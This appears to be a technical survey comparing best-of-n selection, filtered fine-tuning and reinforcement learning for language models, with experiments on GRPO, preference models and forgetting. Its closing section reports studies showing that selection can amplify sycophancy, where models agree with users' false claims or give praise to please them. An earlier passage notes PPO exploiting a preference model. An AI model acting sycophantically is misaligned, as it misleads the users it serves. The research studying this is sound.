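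Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When a fraction p of the answers to a prompt are right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows how much each method's first update favours raising a prompt's pass rate by a given amount. Values are comparable only within a column.

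| Pass rate | Policy gradient, or filtering that keeps every right answer | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Filtering that keeps one right answer out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

At a pass rate of 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them, and GRPO therefore gives such prompts less weight than it would with very large groups. Keeping one right answer per prompt favours hard prompts more strongly than GRPO does, and it gives no extra weight to prompts that the model almost always answers correctly.

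GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between the preference model's scores. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the second set of differences is mostly noise, GRPO still trains on it as strongly as on the first.

### Covering the selected answers or settling on some of them

Filtered fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence from its target q, KL(q, π), while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π, q). Their targets can be almost the same. In the four-answer example, with a 0-or-1 reward and β = 0.1, reinforcement learning's exponential target gives 99.98% of the probability to C and D in their original ratio, nearly matching the filtered target. The direction of the divergence matters when the model can't match its target.

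Suppose a problem has two solutions, each with two steps. One uses method 1 for both steps, and the other uses method 2 for both. Mixing the methods gives a wrong answer. The target gives each solution a probability of 0.5, but the model can't make its second step depend on its first.

- Minimising the forward divergence makes the model choose each method half the time at each step. It covers both solutions, but half of its answers mix the methods and are wrong.
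- Minimising the reverse divergence makes the model always use one method. Every answer is right, but it has lost the other solution.

Real language models can link their steps, but no model matches a target perfectly on every prompt, so a weaker form of the same choice remains. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the reverse direction explains why reinforcement learning often makes models more accurate but less varied. As β shrinks, the reward increasingly dominates the update, and at β = 0 no term in the objective preserves variety, even though the limiting target contains all the right answers.

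Filtered fine-tuning normally has no KL penalty. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web agents, describes its penalty as implicit, applied only by limiting the number of training rounds. Too many passes over the data can still reduce the variety of the model's outputs.

The direction of the divergence doesn't depend on whether the samples are old or new. Kruszewski and colleagues describe an algorithm that minimises the forward divergence with fresh samples by weighting each answer by q/π − 1. When the policy in the example gives C 86% and D 4%, the filtered target gives them 75% and 25%. C's weight is −0.13 and D's is 5.8, so the update lowers C and raises D. A policy gradient with no penalty would raise both, C more than D. With a fixed set of samples from the starting model, the algorithm reduces to filtered fine-tuning. Kruszewski and colleagues also define a family of divergences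 between the two directions, which lets a developer choose how much precision to give up for variety.

### Reaching rare answers

One round of filtered fine-tuning can select only answers that were sampled. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Fine-tuning may still make an unsampled answer more likely, because changing a model's weights affects related answers too, but no score for that answer guides the change.

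Repeated sampling can reach much rarer answers if the score rewards partial progress. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete solution then appears about once in 100,000 samples. Answers with two or three correct steps are common enough to find, and training on them makes correct steps more likely. If an update raises the rate to 30% per step, a complete solution appears about once in 400 samples, and if the next update raises it to 60%, about once in 13.

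Repeated filtered fine-tuning can also improve a model step by step, since it draws new samples each round. Reinforcement learning has the advantage that it may resample hundreds of times in one run, while developers typically repeat filtered fine-tuning only a few times. If the score is 1 for a complete solution and 0 for anything else, neither method has a training signal until it samples a complete solution.

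*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a suitable reward, policy gradient can learn a good output in a time at most inversely proportional to the output's initial probability. This upper bound is 1,000 times longer for an output that starts at one in a million than for one that starts at one in a thousand. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate logit for each output, as in the four-answer example, so it ignores the help that a real model gets from related answers.

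Reinforcement learning can also make rare correct answers harder to reach. D. Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved in at least one of 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The researchers conclude that some correct programs that were already unlikely had become almost unattainable.

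### What each method asks of the preference model

For best-of-n, a preference model only has to rank the answers to each prompt correctly, and Razin and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect ranking is always optimal. A policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the answers the policy is likely to write score almost the same, the gradient is close to zero and training is slow, however accurate the ranking is.

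They measure this spread as the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs. They prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound on the time tenfold, other things being equal.

If the scores are too small, a developer can multiply them all by a constant. Scaling doesn't help when scores differ widely among outputs that the policy almost never writes but barely differ among its usual outputs. The spread of scores across a policy's outputs therefore depends on both the policy and the preference model, so a preference model that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly.

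To test this, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used the ArmoRM preference model as the true reward. They trained five preference models to imitate ArmoRM, each with a different share of comparisons between the Pythia model's own outputs. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table covers ArmoRM and four of the six models, with their scores rescaled to be comparable.

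| Preference model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policy-gradient training with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training with one of the imitations raised ArmoRM's score faster than training with ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83, with accuracy at −0.40, and with the average of the two at 0.94. These figures come from only six preference models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.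 The imitations' advantage was also temporary, since with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

Benchmarks of preference models mostly measure ranking. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually requires the preference model to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, which is close to its task in best-of-4. Malik and colleagues also used 113 preference models to choose among 16 answers from the same language model on seven other tests. The preference models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

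The benchmark predicted PPO results less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 preference models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Preference models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, close to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO. But results fell sharply when the preference model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring preference models hardly improved the policy, possibly because their scores for the policy's own outputs varied little. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own model instead of using that preference model directly.

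The gap between a benchmark's correlation with best-of-n results and its correlation with PPO results may depend on the benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether preference models can follow individual users' tastes, reports weak rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

### Whether selection is reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg argue that supervised fine-tuning on curated data is already reinforcement learning, because the developer's filter defines a 0-or-1 reward and training raises a lower bound on its average. Peters and Schaal had already called reward-weighted regression reinforcement learning in 2007. Qin and Springenberg also cite DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper that wrote filtered fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO as versions of one formula, with a different coefficient on ∇ ln π for each method.

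*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies fitting a policy to recorded actions as supervised learning, even when that policy collected the recordings. The survey describes developers who train specialist robot policies by reinforcement learning and then fine-tune a generalist on recordings of the specialists. It calls this last step supervised distillation, because the generalist only copies actions that another policy has already found.

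*On the Generalization of SFT* shows that any supervised update can be rewritten as a policy gradient, but with a strange implied reward. Getting the same update from fresh samples of the model's output would require giving each token in the training data a reward of one divided by its current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 would get a reward of 100 and one with a probability of 0.5 would get 2, although neither is known to be better. The paper proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels the division.

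The distinction also matters when developers plan training in stages. *TailSFT* (2026) cites Qin and Springenberg's argument but treats reinforcement learning as a separate, later stage. It adjusts supervised fine-tuning to give that stage a better starting point, even if the model scores worse immediately after fine-tuning. Lambert also covers filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in separate chapters.

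Qin and Springenberg's lower bound is mathematically sound, but it doesn't make the two methods interchangeable. It also applies to human-written examples that someone has filtered once, and a model trained on those gets no feedback on its own attempts. Still, there is no sharp boundary between the methods. If a developer resamples after every update and trains on every answer that passes, filtered fine-tuning is exactly REINFORCE with a 0-or-1 reward and no baseline. How far a run is from reinforcement learning depends mainly on how many updates the developer makes before drawing new samples.

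## Measured comparisons of selection and reinforcement learning

The earliest direct comparisons used learned preference models and human judges. Many newer ones use maths or programming problems, where a program can check each answer.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The models searched the web, saved quotations and wrote an answer with references. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained preference models on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. They used these preference models for best-of-n, with n set to 4, 16 or 64, and for PPO with a KL penalty.

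With 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's single answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to those single answers 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, best-of-64 would therefore beat the PPO model in about 61% of comparisons. The best-of-64 answer has the higher proxy score in 98.5% of comparisons with a single sample, so people preferred the lower-scoring answer in about 30% of those comparisons.

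Best-of-64 used more compute per question than the PPO model. It ran 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each, while the PPO model ran one. With more sessions, a model can visit many more websites, and the preference model can judge the results afterwards. Nakano and colleagues also note that PPO needs careful tuning, and that they had trained the preference model mostly on answers from fine-tuned and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit.

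Using best-of-n on the PPO model gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both methods optimise the same preference model, and PPO makes the answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. The researchers left PPO out of their final systems. People preferred the largest system's answers, selected with best-of-64, to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

PPO looked better at first, but much of its lead over the fine-tuned model disappeared once the researchers tuned that model's sampling temperature and number of training passes. A comparison can easily favour reinforcement learning if researchers carefully tune only that method.

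### Sparrow

DeepMind had more success combining the methods in Sparrow, a chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). A preference model predicted which reply people would choose, and a separate rule model estimated the probability that a reply followed each of a set of rules, such as not making threats.

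For best-of-8, Sparrow wrote four replies using search results and four without, then returned the one with the highest combined score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − m))) × (geometric mean of the rule probabilities)

Here r is the reply's preference score and m is the average preference score. When there are many rules, the geometric mean only slightly penalizes a reply for breaking one of them. With 23 rules, a reply with a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the rest loses only 18% of its score. It would still beat a reply that follows every rule and has an average preference score if its preference score were half a point higher.

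The researchers also used both models' scores for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty. People preferred the replies more often with best-of-8, whether the model was only prompted, fine-tuned on good dialogues or trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning plus best-of-8 gave the best results in these preference tests and when people tried to make the chatbot break a rule, which they managed in 8% of conversations.

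Reinforcement learning added little on another measure. Raters checked whether replies that cited evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence, and the table gives the share that passed.

| Model | Without best-of-8 | With best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on good dialogues | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best-of-2) | 78% |

The paper labels its margins for these figures as 90% intervals, but they are only one standard error on each side. A 90% interval around the 78% would extend about 5 points either way, so the difference between 76% and 78% could easily be chance. Whether a reply cited evidence also depended on the model, so raters judged a different set of replies for each model.

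Sparrow's designers had two advantages over WebGPT's when combining best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. They kept collecting new ratings on improved versions of the model, and their reinforcement learning included conversations in which people or another model tried to provoke bad replies. Training can make rule-breaking replies rarer, which matters because best-of-8 can't help when all eight replies break a rule.

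### Later work with learned preference models

In *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, especially when the test inputs differed more from the training inputs, but made the outputs considerably less varied. This loss of variety fits Nakano and colleagues' explanation for why best-of-n added so little on top of PPO.

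In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared RAFT, a form of filtered fine-tuning, with several reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained Llama models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Two simple reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE with a baseline and RLOO, achieved the best proxy scores and win rates. RLOO's baseline for each answer is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

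RAFT's text was about as fluent as theirs, with a similarly varied vocabulary. PPO's text was markedly less fluent, and its answers were the shortest of any method, averaging 16 tokens. If PPO had been the only reinforcement learning method tested, the study could have reached a less favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning.

Using a different preference model could also change which method performs better, since Malik and colleagues found that a preference model with a high benchmark score may still work poorly with PPO.

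### A controlled test with a correctness check

The results of comparisons that use a preference model depend on both how well each method raises the score and how much harm it does when the score is wrong. Checking answers with a program removes the second factor, so the results are easier to interpret, but they don't show which method would do more harm with a faulty preference model.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) asks whether GRPO's advantage comes from its training update or from the data it ends up using. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, so it effectively selects prompts of medium difficulty. If that selection explained its advantage, filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts should do about as well.

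Each problem was a synthetic puzzle with a single integer as its answer. In one, the solver takes the numbers from 7 to 32, keeps the multiples of 7, triples them, finds the remainders after division by 7, subtracts 9 from each and gives the most common result, which is −9. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, attempted each problem eight times. Chaudhry called a problem easy if the model got at least six attempts right, hard if it got at most one right, and medium otherwise.

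He used three sets of training prompts:

- 100 easy problems
- 100 mixed problems, about a third from each level of difficulty
- a curated set of 73 of the mixed problems, which the starting model got right between one and seven times out of eight

For filtered fine-tuning, he sampled 192 answers to each prompt from the starting model, kept all the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and trained on the rest. GRPO sampled eight answers to each of eight prompts at every one of its 300 steps, for a total of 19,200. Filtered fine-tuning also began with 19,200 answers on the easy and mixed sets, but with 14,016 on the curated set. Both methods used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

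Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of learning rate and number of passes for filtered fine-tuning, nine for each prompt set. For GRPO, he used one published recipe with small changes. The table gives percentage accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three random seeds, when the models always chose the most likely next token. The starting model scored 67.3%.

| Training method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
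|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | not tested | not tested | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO led one-round filtered fine-tuning by 8.4, 9.2 and 10.9 points in three comparisons. The 95% interval for the lead on the curated prompts is 6.7 to 15.1 points. Chaudhry registered the curated-prompt comparison before training but added the other two after seeing test results.

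Models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers than those trained with filtered fine-tuning, and more of their answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points. On a harder set of problems, the GRPO models hit the limit so often that Chaudhry drew no conclusions about the difference.

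### What explained the gap

Better prompt selection did not explain GRPO's advantage. Chaudhry had predicted that filtered fine-tuning on the curated set would recover most of that advantage, but it did slightly worse there than on the mixed set. Curating the prompts also made no detectable difference to GRPO, because GRPO already learned nothing from groups with no signal. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30% at the start of training to between 61% and 70% at the end.

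Fresh samples explained some of the gap. In the three-round version, each round after the first sampled from the model trained in the previous round. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, about 30%. However, the three-round version also trained on more answers and took more steps than the single-round version. The 30% is a rough estimate because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

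The remaining 70% could come from any of several differences, which the experiment doesn't separate. GRPO trains on wrong answers as well as right ones, and it drew new samples 300 times instead of three. It also had a higher learning rate and more samples than filtered fine-tuning on the curated prompts.

Keeping every correct answer may also have widened the gap, because it fills the training set with easy problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set, or 7%, solved hard ones. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated prompts came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the filtered models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. Limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might have helped filtered fine-tuning, but Chaudhry didn't test that.

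At a sampling temperature of 1, filtered fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.5% for the starting model to 51–54% after one round, compared with 70–77% for GRPO. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any completed answer in the right format, correct or not, reached 60.3%. The filtered models may therefore have learned mainly to finish their answers properly.

### Solving more problems, or solving them more reliably

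Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98% at least once and the GRPO models about 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. In this test, GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally but did not extend the range of problems it could solve.

Given these figures, best-of-8 with a perfect selector would solve about 80% of the 100 problems using the unmodified starting model, and 87–93% using the GRPO models. A single answer from the GRPO models solves 74–79% of the full set of 300. A perfect selector has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a program has the correct answer to compare against. Best-of-8 would solve fewer problems with a learned preference model.

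On the mixed prompts, filtered fine-tuning took less GPU time than GRPO in the final runs, but the search for its settings may have offset the saving. The final training runs for all three seeds took 7 GPU-hours in total, excluding sampling, compared with 27 for GRPO's three runs. The eight rejected settings, with one run each, took another 22 GPU-hours. On the easy prompts, the three filtered runs took 21 GPU-hours and GRPO's three took 16, because each filtered run made eight passes over nearly 14,000 correct answers.

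Chaudhry stresses that the experiment covers one synthetic task and one model with 4 billion parameters. It used at most 100 training prompts, and the filtered baseline hardly improved on the starting model. GRPO beat this version of filtered fine-tuning, but the results don't show that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general.

### When filtered fine-tuning keeps up

By contrast, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found RAFT competitive with GRPO and PPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They used RAFT to train models on reasoning problems, with only correct answers as training data.

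Their version of RAFT sampled from the current model at every iteration, using prompts from about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's main version sampled answers to at most 100 problems once and then trained on them for several passes, so the model could memorise particular solutions while its data became outdated. Frequent resampling makes filtered fine-tuning much more like reinforcement learning, so it isn't surprising that the results were closer. Chaudhry accepts that these differences could explain the disagreement, but he didn't test a filtered method that resamples at every step.

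Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts whose answers are all wrong, rather than to dividing by the standard deviation. This is compatible with Chaudhry's finding that removing such prompts didn't help, because filtered fine-tuning takes no training examples from a group of wrong answers anyway. Discarding the group matters for methods that would otherwise train on it, such as a policy gradient that scores every wrong answer at −1 and would lower the probability of every answer in the group.

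The value of training on wrong answers remains disputed. Xiong and colleagues recommend more careful ways of using them. Chaudhry cites *The surprising effectiveness of negative reinforcement in LLM reasoning* (2025), which found that penalising wrong answers alone often matched GRPO. Reinforcing right answers alone improved the first attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

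### Best-of-n after reinforcement learning

Bagirov and colleagues found that GRPO can slightly lower the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, so a team that plans to use best-of-n in deployment may not want the model with the highest single-attempt success rate. The choice of reward also affected both rates on CodeContests. When they rewarded the share of tests passed, the success rate was 21.1% for a single attempt and 54.1% for 128 attempts. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, the rates fell to 9.2% and 22.7%.

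Max@k training prepares a model for best-of-n by changing the reward. An answer's new reward is proportional to the average best score across all groups of k answers that include it. The table shows this calculation for four programs and k = 2.

| Share of tests passed | Plain reward minus average | Average best score in its pairs | New reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
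| 0.2 | −0.23 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 1.0 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

Training with the plain reward makes the program that passed half the tests more likely, while training with the new reward makes it slightly less likely and treats the two weakest programs the same. Only the best program becomes more likely under the new reward, because the others would rarely determine the result of best-of-n. Bagirov and colleagues also derived an approximate correction for making several updates on one batch of samples, when the model already differs from the policy that generated them.

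The next table gives the average percentage of tests passed, first for one program and then for the best of 128.

| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
| Plain, 1 update per batch, 1 pass | 39.7 | 68.8 | 33.9 | 58.6 |
| Plain, 3 updates per batch, 1 pass | 40.1 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
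| Plain, 3 updates per batch, 4 passes | 40.4 | 70.3 | 34.7 | 62.7 |
| Max@k, 3 updates per batch, 1 pass | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

With equal numbers of updates and passes, max@k training improved the best-of-128 score by 1.7 points on CodeContests and 0.8 on LiveCodeBench. On CodeContests, it lowered the single-program score by 3.1 points. On LiveCodeBench, longer plain training scored higher at 128 than both the starting model and max@k training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model worse for best-of-n, and performance is worth measuring at the n that users will get.

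Kruszewski and colleagues tested their family of divergences in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The settings that favoured variety proved the most theorems in 256 attempts, while those closer to ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest success rate in a single attempt.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage abilities that the task doesn't use. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reach similar performance on the new task. The paper links forgetting to the KL divergence from the starting model. Reinforcement learning samples from the current model, so it tends to find solutions close to the model's existing behaviour, while supervised training can pull the model towards text it would almost never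 write.

This explanation is a stronger argument against training on another author's answers than against filtered fine-tuning on the model's own. Kruszewski and colleagues note that, of all policies that always answer correctly, the filtered target is the closest to the starting model. In the earlier example with answers A to D, where C and D are right, the filtered target's divergence from the starting model is 1.6 nats, compared with 1.9 nats for a policy that always answers C. A policy that always gave a correct answer that the starting model writes once in a million samples would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

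The RIFT experiments fit this pattern, since training on reference solutions lowered maths accuracy far more than training on the model's own correct answers. A real training run may not reach the ideal filtered target, so a model trained on its own answers can still forget.

Chaudhry found no forgetting on GSM8K. The starting model solved 88.0% of the problems, the one-round filtered models 91–92%, and the GRPO models about 93%. However, the training task and GSM8K both involve arithmetic, and the run that rewarded only the answer format also reached 93%. Unrelated abilities, such as translation or writing, would need separate tests.

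### Choosing a method

Glaese and colleagues note that best-of-n requires a lot of computation in use, while reinforcement learning requires a lot in training but adds none per answer. A developer can combine them, though WebGPT shows that adding the second method may help little if both rely on the same preference model.

Best-of-n is a sensible first test even for a team that intends to train the model. If a trusted judge doesn't prefer the selected answers to random ones, fine-tuning on those answers is unlikely to help, and reinforcement learning would optimise the same unreliable score. If the judge prefers them, the team can estimate whether the model will answer enough questions to justify training.

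| Consideration | Best-of-n | Filtered or reward-weighted fine-tuning | Full reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | None beyond the preference model | One set of samples and an ordinary training run per round | Many cycles of sampling and training, sometimes with several large models in memory |
| Compute per answer | n generations and n scores | One generation | One generation, though answers may become longer |
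| Access to the model's weights | Not required | Required | Required |
| Engineering | Simple: sample, score and choose n | Moderate: standard training code, but the filter, balance of prompts and number of passes need tuning | Demanding: sampling and training must work together, and more settings affect stability |
| Doubtful preference model | Safest choice: keep n small and lower it if answers get worse | Inspect the selected answers first, because mistakes enter the weights | Riskiest choice: collect new labels on the current model's answers and stop early |
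| Task the model often gets right | Works well if the scorer can recognise good answers | Can make good answers more common, but check that the gain isn't only formatting | Can make the model more reliable with a single answer |
| Task the model rarely gets right | Needs a large n and a very accurate scorer | Yields few examples, so use more samples for hard prompts and repeat the round | Can build on partial progress if the score rewards it |
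| Task with no correct samples and no partial credit | No benefit | No useful examples | No useful signal |

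## How selection changes a model's behaviour

A preference model's score can depend on tone, length and agreement with the user as well as on correctness. Selecting for high scores makes any trait that tends to accompany them more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

### When a trait becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the change. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for any other, and let u be the answer's quantile by proxy score. Best-of-n multiplies the probability at quantile u by n × u^(n−1), which averages 1 over the starting model's outputs. The share of answers with the trait therefore changes by

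n × Cov(g, u^(n−1))

where Cov is the covariance over those outputs. The formula is exact when scores are continuous. The trait becomes more common if the answers that have it are over-represented near the top of the ranking, and how near the top matters depends on n.

The table shows two invented cases in which a user states a mistaken belief. Half of the starting model's answers agree with the user and half correct the mistake. In the first case, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agreeing answers score 0.25 higher on average. In the second, every agreeing answer scores 1 and most corrections score 0, but one answer in 100 is an excellent correction that scores 3.

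| n | Winners that agree, small average advantage | Winners that agree, a few excellent corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 56% | 90% |
| 16 | 61% | 85% |
| 64 | 64% | 53% |
| 256 | 67% | 8% |

In the first case, an agreeing answer outscores a correction in 57% of random pairs, and best-of-n amplifies this preference slowly. In the second, as n grows, selection first makes agreement much more common and then nearly eliminates it, because a large batch usually contains an excellent correction. Rare but very persuasive flattery would have the opposite effect. A test at one value of n can therefore be misleading about behaviour at another.

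Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula for the ideal policy under KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with e^(r/β) in place of the power of u. This policy also depends on the size of the scores, so the same preference model can make a trait more common with one method and less common with the other.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first examined whether human preferences encourage it. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's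 probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers then sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected among them with the preference model used to train Claude 2. For comparison, they made a less sycophantic selector from the same preference model by adding an exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

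- Feedback sycophancy is giving a text more praise when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated belief.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, without correcting it.

The ordinary selector consistently produced more sycophantic answers than the modified one. Compared with no selection, however, it reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy and increased only feedback sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, both feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The difference in mimicry may not be due to the method, because the reinforcement learning run used a different starting model and different prompts.

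In another test, Sharma and colleagues told the model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each of 266 misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the Claude 2 preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, still selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, presumably because no answer in those batches corrected the mistake. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model ranked a false answer above a truthful one in the same batch, and drawing more answers wouldn't necessarily have fixed this.

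Other preference models have the same weakness. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and used UltraRM, a preference model with 13 billion parameters, to select the best one. As n grew, the selected comments depended more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from UltraRM's internal activations. When they subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from each comment's score, a larger n made the selected comments less sycophantic. They left the effect on other qualities to future work.

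Experiments by Shapira and colleagues help explain why average results are mixed. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with three public preference models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then ran best-of-n on a separate Llama 3 model. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Average sycophancy could therefore fall even though selection increased it on a large minority of prompts.

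The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may come from style. An encouraging tone, for instance, could raise an answer's score even without the agreement. The tilt still predicted the direction of change in answers that the Llama model wrote without those instructions.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop KL-penalised reinforcement learning from making them more common. To calculate it, they divide the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers by the same average among corrections, then multiply the logarithm of that ratio by β. If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. Suppose β is 1, agreeing answers score 0 or 2 with equal probability, and corrections always score 1. The averages are 4.2 and 2.7, so the penalty is 0.43, even though both groups have the same mean score. The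 result is a theorem about the ideal policy, and applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement with a false claim.

### How much sycophancy comes from people

People's preference for agreement may be weaker than these results suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three sets of human comparisons by how much each answer validated the user.

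| Data set | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For false claims about morals or relationships, preferred answers were still 23.4 percentage points more validating in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points less validating in Community Alignment. The data sets differ in who chose the answers and what they were asked to judge, so a developer's choice of data could affect whether selection makes a model more or less validating.

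A preference model may learn to score agreement itself highly, even from a data set in which agreement is usually deserved. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more validating one 59% of the time, excluding ties. A preference model that learned only this preference for validation would behave much like the first case in the earlier table.

Many developers now score responses using a language model with written grading criteria, and those criteria can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against criteria that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

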